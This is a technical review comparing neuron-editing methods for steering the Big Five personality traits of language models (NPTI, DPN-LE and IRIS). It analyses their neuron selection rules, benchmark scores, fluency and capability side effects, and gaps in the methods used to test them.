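Counting how often a neuron fires also leaves out how strongly it fires. The method misses a neuron that fires on every token but twice as strongly in extraverted text, because its δ is zero. It can also select a neuron whose activation fluctuates around zero, even though that neuron contributes little at either pole of the trait.

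Deng and colleagues illustrate the selection with neuron 12,975 in layer 15, from the high group for agreeableness. Its values were mostly positive when the model played an agreeable person and mostly negative when it played a disagreeable one. They compare it to the "sentiment neuron" that earlier researchers found in a much smaller network, whose sign matched the sentiment of the text. They also note that the values for the disagreeable persona cluster near zero. Some of that clustering occurs because SiLU never returns less than about −0.28. This neuron is one example from a group of 21,008, so it does not show how cleanly a typical member separates the two personas.

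### The edit

To push a trait up, NPTI changes the gate outputs at every token:

- for the high group, g becomes g + γ · a₉₅ · f(δ);
- for the low group, g becomes min(0, g);
- for all other neurons, g stays the same.

To push the trait down, it swaps the two groups. The factor a₉₅ is the 95th percentile of the neuron's own values, so a neuron that normally takes large values gets a larger boost. The weight f depends on how different the two firing frequencies were:

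f(δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(|δ| − 0.15)))

With the setting for LLaMA-3-8B, γ = 1.4, and a neuron whose a₉₅ is 2, the boosts at two values of δ are

- δ = 0.10: f = 1 / (1 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.378, so the boost is 1.4 × 2 × 0.378 ≈ 1.06;
- δ = 0.30: f = 1 / (1 + e^−1.5) ≈ 0.818, so the boost is 1.4 × 2 × 0.818 ≈ 2.29.

Tripling δ roughly doubles the boost. Because f cannot exceed 1, even a perfectly selective neuron gets only about 2.6 times the weight of one at the threshold.

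The formula uses a₉₅ to scale the boost but does not cap the resulting activation, although Deng and colleagues say that a₉₅ keeps the change within each neuron's upper bounds. In the second case, a neuron at zero moves to 2.29, above its a₉₅ of 2, which it normally exceeds on only 5% of tokens. At γ = 1.4, the boost exceeds a₉₅ for every neuron with δ above about 0.24.

The clamp, min(0, g), is gentler because it only prevents a neuron from firing. It sets positive gate outputs to zero and leaves negative ones unchanged. Everything the edit needs can be stored in advance. The paper's code repository, RUCAIBox's *NPTI*, lists each selected neuron's layer, index, |δ|, firing frequency and a₉₅.

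Because NPTI edits gate outputs, a boost of b to neuron i adds b·uᵢ·wᵢ to the residual stream, and its direction depends on the sign of uᵢ. The boost of 1.06 adds 0.53wᵢ at a token where uᵢ is 0.5 and −0.53wᵢ at a token where uᵢ is −0.5. The clamp has the same property, since it removes a contribution whose sign also depends on uᵢ. For a whole layer, the change in the stream when the trait goes up is

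Σ bᵢuᵢwᵢ (high group) − Σ gᵢuᵢwᵢ (low-group neurons that were firing).

NPTI's effective steering vector thus changes with every token rather than staying fixed, which may be an advantage. The boost strengthens whatever a neuron would have contributed in that context, and does almost nothing where uᵢ is close to zero. However, the selection rule ignores uᵢ. The high scores show that the edits together move the output in the intended direction, but not how many individual neurons help.

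### Scores on LLaMA-3-8B

Deng and colleagues compared NPTI with five other methods. Two are prompts. The simple prompt uses one adjective, such as "extraverted", and the detailed prompt, known as P², uses a description written by ChatGPT. The other three are ActAdd, fine-tuning, and PAS, which shifts the outputs of selected attention heads. The last column is a separate fluency rating, also out of 10.

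| Method | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness | Average | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPTI | 9.64 | 9.25 | 9.86 | 9.92 | 8.50 | 9.43 | 9.86 |
| Simple prompt | 9.72 | 9.24 | 9.50 | 7.18 | 6.31 | 8.39 | 9.94 |
| Detailed prompt | 9.68 | 9.24 | 9.46 | 9.54 | 9.21 | 9.43 | 9.92 |
| PAS | 6.48 | 6.69 | 7.57 | 6.98 | 6.93 | 6.93 | 9.94 |
| ActAdd | 8.20 | 6.61 | 8.84 | 8.90 | 8.52 | 8.20 | 8.87 |
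| Fine-tuning | 9.87 | 9.23 | 9.86 | 9.42 | 9.66 | 9.61 | 9.84 |

NPTI and the detailed prompt have the same average but do better on different traits. NPTI is about 0.4 points ahead on extraversion and neuroticism, and the prompt is 0.7 ahead on openness. These three differences are probably more than sampling noise, since the published variances and the number of test questions imply a standard error of roughly 0.09 to 0.16 points for each difference. The differences on agreeableness and conscientiousness could be sampling noise. NPTI's ratings also varied less from one answer to the next, with an average variance of 0.49 against 0.83 for the detailed prompt.

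Scores also vary for reasons other than sampling error. Zheng and colleagues reran the simple prompt on the same model and got 7.42 for openness instead of 6.31, and 8.04 for neuroticism instead of 7.18. Comparisons within a paper are therefore safer than comparisons between papers, and NPTI's large lead over the simple prompt on those two traits depends partly on which set of runs is used.

NPTI scored 9.43 to ActAdd's 8.20, but ActAdd is an early dense method and had the worst fluency in the table. Feng and colleagues' persona vectors, which are also dense directions, scored 9.60 on the same benchmark, so NPTI's lead over ActAdd does not show that editing neurons works better than steering along dense directions.

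The fluency ratings also need care, because the judge is instructed to ignore informal language and NPTI can make the text very informal. A fluency score of 9.86 evidently doesn't rule out changes that most readers would notice at once. Wei and colleagues print an agreeable NPTI answer full of dropped letters ("walkin'", "prioritizin'"), while the simple prompt's answer to the same question has none. Their extraverted example begins normally and ends in long runs of capitals that barely make sense.

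Human raters separated the methods less clearly than the judge did. Deng and colleagues had five people rank five methods, excluding ActAdd, on their answers to 200 questions. NPTI had the best average rank, 2.27, followed by the detailed prompt at 2.32 and fine-tuning at 2.37. It was clearly ahead only on neuroticism, at 1.85 against 2.28 for the detailed prompt. When Wei and colleagues asked five psychology students to rank four methods, the detailed prompt came out ahead of NPTI, at 2.42 against 2.62. Together, the two studies give no good reason to think that readers find NPTI's personalities more convincing than prompted ones.

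NPTI takes little compute. The search for neurons took 0.11 seconds per question on one graphics processor, or about an hour for a trait's 36,000 questions, and fine-tuning took more than twice as long. Answering a question took 0.09 seconds with the edit, compared with 0.08 for prompting. Deng and colleagues found mostly small losses on tests of mathematics, instruction following and common sense. The largest was 7 points, on common-sense questions when the model was edited for high neuroticism. Zheng and colleagues later measured much larger losses.

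### Other models

The method also works on other models, though better on some than on others. The table gives scores averaged over the five traits. The first four rows come from Deng and colleagues, and the last four from reruns by Wei and colleagues on newer models.

| Model | NPTI | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 9.43 | 8.39 | 9.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.47 | 8.55 | 8.27 |
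| Mistral-7B | 8.22 | 7.98 | 7.41 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.15 | 7.91 | 8.86 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 9.28 | 6.87 | 7.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.83 | 8.63 | 9.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.81 | 8.81 | 9.27 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.55 | 9.20 | 9.37 |

NPTI was weakest in Mistral, where it scored 7.43 on agreeableness, a full point below the simple prompt, and 7.18 on openness. Openness was also its lowest-scoring trait in Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.

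Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, follows personality descriptions poorly. It scores only 7.90 when prompted with one, but 9.28 with NPTI. NPTI finds its neurons by comparing the model's own answers under such descriptions, so the edit must be amplifying a difference that the prompts produce only weakly. This gives NPTI a real advantage over prompting in small models. Most scores for the larger models are already close to the maximum, so PersonalityBench can no longer distinguish good methods from very good ones. Wei and colleagues describe it as a relatively simple benchmark on which baselines saturate.

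### Several traits at once

Deng and colleagues also edited the neurons for two traits together and published six examples. In one, they made the model open and unconscientious and asked whether it would cancel a family trip for a new adventure activity. The edited model answered yes, while the model given a simple prompt naming both traits answered no.

The examples suggest that combinations of traits work, but they are not scored, and they are compared with the weaker kind of prompt. The main evaluation rates each answer only for the trait being controlled, so it cannot detect changes in other traits. With tens of thousands of neurons per trait, the groups probably overlap somewhat, and a neuron could even be in the high group for one trait and the low group for another.

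### Strength, threshold and weighting

Ablations, experiments that change one part of a method at a time, show how the settings affect personality and fluency. Raising γ makes the trait stronger but the text less fluent. Deng and colleagues chose the γ that gave the highest trait score while keeping fluency at about the level of the prompts. Removing the weight f, so that every selected neuron gets the full boost, barely changed the trait scores but made the text much less fluent for most traits. This suggests that the neurons with small δ, whose boost f reduces the most, would harm fluency more than they strengthen the trait if boosted fully.

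Lowering the threshold to admit more neurons kept raising the trait score but reduced fluency. NPTI uses a threshold of 10% because fluency levelled off there. Neurons with even smaller differences in firing frequency therefore still raise the trait score somewhat. The experiment doesn't show whether this is because they carry information about the trait or because editing more neurons makes the total push stronger. Reducing γ as the set grows, so that the total push stays constant, would separate the two explanations.

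### Where the neurons are and where editing works

The selected neurons are concentrated in the deeper layers of LLaMA-3-8B. Deng and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that the last feed-forward blocks matter most for conceptual knowledge. Wei and colleagues apply the same 10% threshold separately to 30 topics and find the highest concentrations in the middle and final layers.

Deng and colleagues got a different result when they edited neurons for agreeableness and neuroticism in just one layer or in five consecutive layers. The middle layers had the largest effect, and the lower ones also mattered. No small group of layers worked as well as editing all of them, so NPTI edits every layer.

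The two findings are compatible because they come from measuring different things. A count of selected neurons shows where activity differs between the poles, and a difference that arises in an early layer can carry through to all the later ones. The last layers also help choose the next word, and extraverted and introverted answers use different words. An edit near the end of the model has fewer layers left through which to influence the text than an edit in the middle. If the deep layers contain more of the selected neurons but editing them has less effect, many of those neurons probably reflect the personality of the text without doing much to produce it.

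### What the persona prompts select

NPTI selects neurons that fire at different frequencies in two sets of answers, each written under a different personality description. A neuron's firing frequency can differ between the two sets for several reasons. The neuron may help produce sociable behaviour. It may respond to the description itself, which stays in the context and is available to the attention blocks at every token. Or it may respond to features of the text that accompany the persona, such as exclamation marks, slang or statements like "I'm an introvert".

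The edited text shows signs of the last kind. Deng and colleagues print an NPTI answer in which a model edited to be introverted and conscientious writes, "As an introvert, I prefer quieter environments". Introverts don't usually say that they are introverts when someone asks how they get their work done. The dropped letters in the agreeable answer suggest the same thing, since agreeableness has no obvious connection with spelling. A model's stereotype of a trait includes a way of talking, and the search can't exclude it.

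The evaluation also cannot rule out that NPTI captures a caricature of each trait. ChatGPT wrote the descriptions from the facets of each trait and also scored the answers, with instructions to consider factors that show the trait. An edit that reproduces the effect of the description will therefore score well even if that effect is a caricature. The evaluation isn't entirely circular, because the test questions come from another source and human judges also ranked NPTI highly. But the judges compared how strongly the answers expressed a named trait, and a caricature can do well at that too.

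A direct check would feed the finished answers back into the model without the descriptions and compute δ again. Neurons that respond only to the descriptions would drop out. Using text written by real extraverts and introverts would also remove the model's stereotypes from the search. Deng and colleagues report neither experiment.

### The prompt at test time

If the model's prompt also included a persona description during testing, the scores would overstate what editing the neurons can do. The appendix of Deng and colleagues' paper contains three prompts for generating answers. The first has a slot for an adjective, the second has a slot for a full description, and the third, for responses "without personality induction", mentions no trait. The paper explicitly links the third prompt to the fine-tuned models but is less explicit that NPTI uses it. RUCAIBox's description of the code names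 the script that edits neurons and answers questions but does not give the prompt.

Later results make it likely that NPTI's prompt contains no persona. When Wei and colleagues varied the edit strength γ between 0.9 and 1.5, NPTI scored below the detailed prompt at the lower strengths. If NPTI's prompt had already described the trait, a weak edit should have scored at least about as well as the description alone. They attribute the low scores mainly to the method's "preset prompt", which is also consistent with that prompt being a neutral instruction that does not help.

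Even the neutral prompt, though, asks the model to play a human. It begins "Imagine you are a real person rather than a language model" and asks for authentic thoughts and emotions. This moves the model away from its usual assistant manner before the edit begins, and probably makes any personality easier to bring out. The scores therefore don't show how strongly the same edit would affect the answer to an ordinary request, such as a question about tax law.

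### The missing random control

Deng and colleagues did not edit a random set of neurons for comparison. The main scores are still informative without one, because a random edit that only disturbed the model would affect the high and low versions similarly and score about 6. NPTI scores above 9, so the choice of neurons and the direction of each change must carry information about the trait.

A random control would matter more for the claim that these particular neurons govern personality. NPTI edits an average of about 1,350 neurons per layer, and editing other sets of neurons could change the residual stream in a similar way. A useful control would edit the same number of neurons in each layer, drawn from those that missed the threshold. It would boost or clamp them according to the sign of their small δ, with γ adjusted so that the overall strength of the edit matched NPTI's. If this controlled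 the trait nearly as well, the 10% threshold would be a convenient cutoff and would not separate personality neurons from the rest.

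## DPN-LE: editing half a percent of the neurons

NPTI changes about 43,000 neurons to control one trait, and many of them may be unnecessary. In April 2026, Zheng and colleagues released DPN-LE (Dual Personality Neuron Localization and Editing), which edits about 1,400 neurons. They published the paper that July in the *Findings* of ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

DPN-LE scores almost as high as NPTI on PersonalityBench. The evidence that it does less damage to the model's other abilities is weaker, because most measurements of that damage use a lower intervention strength than the one that produced the high scores.

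### Choosing the neurons

The search uses the first 1,000 PersonalityBench questions for a trait. The model reads each question with a description of someone at the high end and with a description of someone at the low end, drawn at random from 80 descriptions for each. DPN-LE records every neuron's value after gating at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. It then selects neurons layer by layer:

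1. For each neuron, compute the mean difference s = mean(high) − mean(low).
2. Divide s by the neuron's typical spread to get *Cohen's d*, a standard measure of how far apart two groups are: d = s / √((σ²_high + σ²_low) / 2), where σ² is the variance within each group of prompts.
3. Keep a neuron only if |d| is above 0.8 and |s| is in the top 0.5% of its layer.

The two conditions exclude different neurons. Suppose the top 0.5% begins at |s| = 0.3. DPN-LE would drop a neuron with s = 0.02 and a spread of 0.01 because its difference is too small, even though its d is 2. It would also drop one with s = 0.5 and a spread of 1, because its d is only 0.5. It would keep one with s = 0.5 and a spread of 0.4, which has a d of 1.25.

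An effect size of 0.8 is conventionally considered large, but the two groups still overlap a great deal. If a neuron's values are normally distributed, someone who saw one value could correctly guess which description the prompt contained about 66% of the time.

A layer of LLaMA-3-8B has 14,336 neurons, so the top 0.5% is about 72. DPN-LE edits 20 of the 32 layers and changes 1,424 neurons per trait on average, which is about 0.3% of the model's neurons and one-thirtieth of NPTI's total. The number of neurons doesn't show how large the edit is, because DPN-LE picks the neurons with the largest differences.

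Because DPN-LE records values before the model writes anything, the slang and exclamation marks of an in-character answer can't affect which neurons it selects, unlike in NPTI's search. But like NPTI's search, it may pick neurons that respond to the description, and it may also pick ones that help determine the first word of the reply.

### Adding the difference back

DPN-LE adds γs to each selected neuron to raise a trait and subtracts γs to lower it. It edits layers 12 to 31, counting from 0, because the high and low prompts form separate clusters from layer 12 onwards. Since the edit comes after gating, it adds one fixed dense vector to the residual stream in each of these layers.

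At γ = 1, each selected neuron's activation shifts by the full distance between its low and high averages. If its unedited activation is halfway between the two, γ = 0.5 would raise it to the high average. Strengths around 1 would therefore push the selected neurons beyond their usual range, which may make up for leaving more than 99% of the layer unchanged.

A second version, DPN-LE_w, multiplies each change by a weight between 0.75 and 1, with higher weights for neurons with larger |d|. The table gives trait and fluency scores out of 10, averaged over the five traits, at increasing strengths.

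| γ | Uniform: trait | Uniform: fluency | Weighted: trait | Weighted: fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.32 | 9.98 | 7.12 | 10.00 |
| 0.8 | 8.02 | 9.85 | 7.84 | 9.89 |
| 1.0 | 8.59 | 9.33 | 8.33 | 9.63 |
| 1.2 | 8.85 | 8.17 | 8.68 | 8.84 |
| 1.5 | 8.49 | 5.42 | 8.66 | 6.58 |

The useful range is narrow. At γ = 1.5, the uniform version scores 2.67 for fluency on extraversion, close to the minimum of 2, and 6.20 for the trait, which indicates almost no control.

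Zheng and colleagues describe the weighted version as more robust because it stays more fluent at high strengths. Most of this difference probably comes from the weights making the edit smaller. If the weights are spread evenly, they average 0.875, so the weighted version at γ = 1 should behave like the uniform one at γ = 0.875. Interpolating between the uniform results gives a trait score of 8.23 and a fluency of 9.66 at that strength, close to the weighted version's 8.33 and 9.63.

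### Trait scores, fluency and questionnaires

The main results for LLaMA-3-8B use strengths chosen separately for each trait and direction. The NPTI scores are those Deng and colleagues published.

| Trait | DPN-LE | DPN-LE_w | NPTI | DPN-LE fluency | NPTI fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 9.47 | 9.56 | 9.64 | 8.98 | 9.72 |
| Conscientiousness | 8.75 | 8.64 | 9.25 | 9.04 | 9.96 |
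| Extraversion | 8.82 | 8.79 | 9.86 | 9.02 | 9.88 |
| Neuroticism | 9.93 | 9.95 | 9.92 | 9.80 | 9.91 |
| Openness | 8.58 | 8.58 | 8.50 | 8.56 | 9.83 |
| Average | 9.11 | 9.10 | 9.43 | 9.08 | 9.86 |

DPN-LE matches NPTI on neuroticism and openness but scores a point lower on extraversion. Its text is also less fluent on every trait, so editing fewer neurons did not improve fluency. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, a detailed personality prompt scored higher than DPN-LE on both measures, with an average trait score of 9.35 and a fluency of 9.90.

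In Qwen2.5-7B, DPN-LE averaged 8.89 and the weighted version 8.80, ahead of the simple prompt at 8.44 and the detailed one at 8.19. Zheng and colleagues leave NPTI out of this comparison. Deng and colleagues had already tested NPTI on the same model, where it averaged 9.47 and scored higher than DPN-LE on all five traits. The prompt averages in the two papers differ by only about 0.1, so the 0.58 gap between NPTI and DPN-LE is unlikely to come from differences in scoring.

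DPN-LE was also much worse at reproducing the questionnaire answers of 300 real people. Its total error over the five traits was 6.75 (6.64 with weights), compared with 3.50 for NPTI and 4.41 for PAS, which shifts attention heads. Giving LLaMA-3-8B a few examples in the prompt also gave a lower error, 5.96. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between sparse editing and matching individuals. But NPTI and PAS, unlike DPN-LE, used each person's scores on a shorter questionnaire to guide the edit, and this extra information could explain the gap by itself.

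### The strength used for the capability tests

Zheng and colleagues measured the side effects with three tests: GSM8K (math word problems), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TriviaQA (factual recall). The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, averaged over the five traits. Scores are accuracy for GSM8K and exact match for the other two. The number after each test is the unedited model's score.

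| Test | Direction | NPTI, γ = 1.4 | DPN-LE, γ = 0.8 | DPN-LE_w, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (75.4) | High | −16.0 | −10.3 | −7.1 |
| GSM8K | Low | −40.8 | −5.1 | −5.9 |
| HotpotQA (13.0) | High | +0.5 | −1.6 | −1.0 |
| HotpotQA | Low | −1.5 | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| TriviaQA (66.4) | High | −5.1 | −6.2 | −4.0 |
| TriviaQA | Low | −6.5 | −8.2 | −5.9 |

DPN-LE has a large advantage over NPTI only on GSM8K. On TriviaQA, its uniform version loses more than NPTI in both directions. Its weighted version loses 1.1 and 0.6 points less than NPTI, or about 11 and 6 answers out of 1,000. Zheng and colleagues overstate this when they call it "substantially outperforming" NPTI.

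The larger problem is that the side effects of a weak DPN-LE edit are being compared with those of a strong NPTI edit. At γ = 0.8, DPN-LE's average trait score is 8.02 rather than 9.11, and the weighted version's is 7.84. A model that does not respond to steering scores 6, so DPN-LE at this strength separates the high and low versions by 2.02 points, compared with 3.43 for NPTI.

The 9.11 comes from higher strengths in most cases:

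| Trait | Strength for high | Strength for low |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Extraversion | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Neuroticism | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Openness | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The capability tests used the matching strength for only three of the ten edits, which allows a fairer comparison with NPTI:

| Edit | GSM8K: DPN-LE | GSM8K: NPTI | TriviaQA: DPN-LE | TriviaQA: NPTI |
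|---|---|---|---|---|
| High extraversion | −6.0 | −14.6 | −11.8 | −8.0 |
| High neuroticism | −18.8 | −27.6 | −13.5 | −3.8 |
| High openness | −15.6 | −17.6 | −2.8 | −6.6 |

DPN-LE loses about a third less than NPTI on GSM8K but about 50% more on TriviaQA. On HotpotQA, DPN-LE loses 1.9 points on average, while NPTI gains 1.1. Three edits are a small sample, but these results don't support the claim that DPN-LE preserves general abilities better overall.

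All five low-trait edits need strengths between 1.0 and 1.5, but Zheng and colleagues did not measure side effects at those strengths. DPN-LE's reported advantage on GSM8K is greatest for these edits. Raising the strength from 0.8 to 1.2 lowers the average fluency score by 1.68 points, so the losses on GSM8K would probably grow too.

### The dispute over NPTI's side effects

DPN-LE's advantage on GSM8K also depends on how much accuracy NPTI loses on that benchmark. Deng and colleagues reported small changes, from +0.3 to −4.1 points. When Zheng and colleagues ran NPTI themselves, accuracy fell by 5 to 66 points. With the edit for low openness, the model solved only about 9% of the problems.

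Wei and colleagues provide a third measurement, from a related method that uses the same definition of a neuron and the same 10% threshold but adjusts the edit to the topic of the question. All three papers used LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, and the unedited model scored similarly in each, with 77.9 for Deng and colleagues, 78.8 for Wei and colleagues and 75.4 for Zheng and colleagues. The table gives the changes in points.

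| Edit | NPTI, Deng and colleagues | Related method, Wei and colleagues | NPTI, Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreeableness | −1.1 | −6.4 | −15.1 |
| Low agreeableness | −3.2 | +1.0 | −33.2 |
| High conscientiousness | +0.3 | −0.9 | −5.2 |
| Low conscientiousness | −1.9 | −8.4 | −29.3 |
| High extraversion | −1.2 | −5.3 | −14.6 |
| Low extraversion | −3.4 | −3.4 | −60.3 |
| High neuroticism | −2.4 | −2.1 | −27.6 |
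| Low neuroticism | −0.5 | +0.9 | −15.1 |
| High openness | −0.8 | −1.0 | −17.6 |
| Low openness | −4.1 | −9.5 | −66.0 |

The two sets of NPTI results differ about fifteenfold in magnitude but have nearly the same pattern. Low openness, low extraversion and low agreeableness are the three worst edits in both, and high conscientiousness is the mildest. The correlation between the two sets across the ten edits is 0.93. Both experiments probably measured the same effects, and something in the second made them much larger. A coding error that simply broke the model would be unlikely to reproduce this order.

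One possible explanation is the intervention strength. Zheng and colleagues used γ = 1.4 for every trait, the value stated in the NPTI paper, but in Deng and colleagues' plot of strengths for openness, the chosen value lies between 0.4 and 0.9. The rerun therefore boosted the openness neurons at least 1.5 times as much as the original, which may explain part of the 66-point drop. The plot for extraversion covers 0.9 to 1.5, so the strength can explain the 60-point drop for low extraversion only if the original value was below 1.4.

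Another candidate is the test prompt. Deng and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both followed the settings in the official Llama documentation. Zheng and colleagues report the number of questions but not the prompt or how they extracted the final answer. GSM8K prompts often include worked solutions, which show the model how to lay out its reasoning and where to put the answer. Without them, a model edited to sound reserved or incurious might skip the reasoning steps, refuse the problem or give the answer in a form that the scoring program misses.

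Two observations fit this explanation. The low-openness model still answered about 55% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, so it had not lost the ability to answer questions in general. Deng and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both noticed that edits which improved scores made the model explain its answers in more detail, so an edit that shortens answers could lower the score without affecting the model's arithmetic. Reading a sample of the wrong answers would show whether they contain bad arithmetic, no working or a correct answer in an unexpected form.

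The published code does not resolve this, because RUCAIBox's description lists scripts for finding neurons, answering the personality questions and scoring the replies, but none for GSM8K. Anyone repeating that test has to write part of the procedure, and small choices there can affect the result. Zheng and colleagues could have checked their version of NPTI on PersonalityBench, but they copied the trait scores in their comparison from the original paper.

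The paper's scoring also seems to differ from its description. For TriviaQA, the paper reports exact match, which requires an answer identical to the reference, and F1, which measures word overlap. An exact match has complete overlap, so the average F1 should never be lower than the exact-match score, but the unedited model scores 66.4 on exact match and 60.6 on F1. Perhaps the program counts any reply containing the right answer as an exact match. This doesn't show that the GSM8K scores are wrong, but it is a reason to want the full evaluation code before relying on them.

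The smaller losses are probably the better estimate for a model given the standard GSM8K prompt, because two groups found changes below 10 points in that setting. The larger losses may be real for other prompts, but they should not serve as a general estimate of NPTI's effect on reasoning, since the rerun used a higher strength for openness than the original experiment and may also have used a different prompt.

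### Whether the mask helps

DPN-LE is a steering vector with a mask that sets most of its entries to zero. The most direct test of the mask would be to remove it and add the full difference s in the same layers, but Zheng and colleagues did not run this test or try a random mask of the same size. They criticise dense steering for disturbing neurons unrelated to personality, but none of their baselines adds a dense vector to the residual stream or the feed-forward blocks.

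The closest evidence is a test that varied the share of neurons edited in each layer. At γ = 1, increasing the share from 0.5% to 3% raised the average trait score only from 8.59 to 8.68 and cut fluency from 9.33 to 7.78. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a small set of highly specific neurons works better than a larger one. However, as in NPTI's threshold test, editing more neurons at the same γ also makes the overall intervention stronger.

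Most of this difference disappears when the two sets are compared at equal fluency. The last column gives the smaller set's trait score, estimated by interpolating between the tested strengths.

| Trait | Fluency | Trait score, 3% of neurons | Trait score, 0.5% at the same fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 9.42 | 9.00 | 8.90 |
| Conscientiousness | 9.11 | 8.62 | 8.54 |
| Extraversion | 5.16 | 7.22 | 7.14 |
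| Neuroticism | 8.45 | 9.70 | 9.83 |
| Openness | 6.77 | 8.87 | 8.75 |

The scores differ by no more than 0.13 points, and the larger set is slightly ahead on four traits. Within this range, adding neurons has about the same effect as raising the strength. The result can't be extended to the unmasked vector, which would change 200 times as many neurons as DPN-LE, but it suggests that 0.5% is a convenient setting rather than the natural size of a group of personality neurons.

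Researchers have run the missing comparison for other behaviours. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) steered models to decline ambiguous questions by changing a few neurons, the top 50 or 100, or the full vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing three neurons made the model decline 52.0% of the questions in one dataset, compared with 58.2% for 100 neurons. In Gemma 7B, on another dataset, the model declined 11.6% of the questions when one neuron was changed and 56.8% with the full vector. DPN-LE needs its own test because a small mask can keep most of an effect in one model and lose most of it in another.

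Dense steering does not always have large side effects. Feng and colleagues tested one of their vector methods on three models and found that accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, changed by at most one point. Bhandari and colleagues found somewhat larger changes in Gemma-3-4B, with losses of up to 3.9 points on MMLU and 6 on the science test ARC-Challenge. These results don't support the idea that dense steering must do more damage than DPN-LE. They don't show that it is safer either, because both tests are multiple-choice, which may be easier for a steered model than writing out a solution to a GSM8K problem.

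### Are the neurons exclusive to a trait?

Zheng and colleagues make two claims about the selected neurons that don't follow from the selection rule. They call the neurons "trait-exclusive", meaning that each responds strongly to only one end of a trait, and they say that the selection excludes neurons involved in general language processing.

DPN-LE divides its neurons into a high group and a low group by the sign of s, so the groups can't overlap, and their separation is not evidence about the model. A neuron that averages 1.0 under high descriptions and 0.5 under low ones would be in the high group if it passed the thresholds, although it is active in both cases. The rule also doesn't use ordinary text or mathematics, so it can't detect whether a neuron has other uses.

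The appendix makes exclusivity look less likely still. It gives the number of neurons in layer 12 of LLaMA-3-8B that pass the effect-size threshold alone:

| Trait | Neurons with \|d\| above 0.8 | Share of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 5,799 | 40.5% |
| Neuroticism | 4,186 | 29.2% |
| Extraversion | 4,124 | 28.8% |
| Conscientiousness | 3,499 | 24.4% |
| Agreeableness | 3,067 | 21.4% |

On average, 4,135 neurons in this layer have a large effect, and DPN-LE edits about 72 of them. If the other 19 edited layers had similar shares, about 83,000 neurons would have a large effect, almost twice as many as NPTI edits. So the information about which description the model has read is spread across many neurons, and those DPN-LE doesn't edit are often just as selective by its own measure, but their activations differ by a smaller absolute amount.

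The effect-size threshold removes so few neurons that selecting by magnitude alone would produce almost the same edit. Zheng and colleagues report that, in the two cases with the most noise, it removes only 1% to 4% of the neurons already in the top 0.5% by magnitude. The published totals are consistent with this, since 20 layers with 72 neurons each would give 1,440, and DPN-LE edits 1,424 on average.

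The removed neurons probably have real differences and a large spread. The DPN-LE paper describes them as noise, with differences that may have arisen by chance, but with 1,000 prompts at each end, a neuron with no real difference would almost never reach a |d| of even 0.2.

Zheng and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B, saying that differences between the two kinds of prompt are weaker in that model. But in layer 14, the first layer they edit in Qwen, 34% to 50% of the neurons pass the original threshold of 0.8, a larger share than in LLaMA. The effect sizes are not smaller in Qwen, although the absolute differences may be.

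Many neurons must also respond to more than one trait. The five rows add up to 20,675 passes, but the layer has only 14,336 neurons. Since each neuron can pass at most five times, at least 1,585 neurons pass for two or more traits, and the true number is probably much higher. DPN-LE edits only a few neurons for each trait, and those five sets could still be separate, but Zheng and colleagues do not report how much they overlap. They also score only the trait they are trying to change, so their results would not show unintended changes in the others.

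DPN-LE bases its case for separate groups of personality neurons and multifunctional neurons partly on principal component analysis plots. The plots show two slightly overlapping clusters, and its interpretation is that the overlap contains neurons used for both personality and general knowledge. But each point is a prompt, not a neuron, so the clusters show that the high and low descriptions are easy to tell apart from the activations of the whole layer. That would be true even if every neuron carried a little of the information.

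## IRIS: choosing neurons by situation

NPTI and DPN-LE each choose one set of neurons per trait and edit the same set whatever the user asks. In April 2026, Wei and colleagues questioned whether one set works in every situation. Being outgoing at a party and being outgoing about money are different behaviours, and a model might use different neurons for them. Their method, IRIS (Identify-Retrieve-Steer), stores separate neurons for each of 30 topics and weights them by how well each topic matches the current question.

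IRIS scores slightly higher than NPTI on average, but topic matching may not be the reason. If the code follows the paper's formula, the matching has little effect on the edit.

### The person–situation debate

The idea comes from a long dispute in psychology. Early researchers expected people to keep roughly the same rank on a trait across situations, so that the most talkative child at dinner would also be among the most talkative at play. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) recounts how Theodore Newcomb tested this in 1929 with 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp and found an average correlation of only about 0.14. Mischel's 1968 review of such results set off an argument over whether the person or the situation matters more. Many researchers responded by averaging behaviour over situations, which reveals stable differences between people. *A Cognitive-Affective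 System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) argued that averaging hides another stable difference, which is when each person shows a behaviour. At a later camp, one child was unusually aggressive when warned by an adult, and another when approached in a friendly way by a peer. Each child's pattern of verbal aggression over five types of situation correlated at 0.47, on average, between two separate sets of occasions.

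### Do trait neurons depend on the topic?

To look for something similar in models, Wei and colleagues sorted the PersonalityBench search questions into 30 topics, such as "money and finance", and applied NPTI's firing-frequency rule to each topic separately. For each combination of trait and topic, they built a vector with one entry per neuron. Each entry is the neuron's firing frequency if the rule selects that neuron and zero otherwise.

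They then plotted these vectors with PCA for LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. The two most distant topics within a trait were about as far apart as two different traits, and similar topics lay close together. They conclude that changing the situation can shift the model's representation as much as changing the trait.

The comparison is biased towards this conclusion, because 30 topics form 435 pairs, and the most distant of these is likely to be far apart. A typical distance between topics would be a fairer comparison for the distance between traits.

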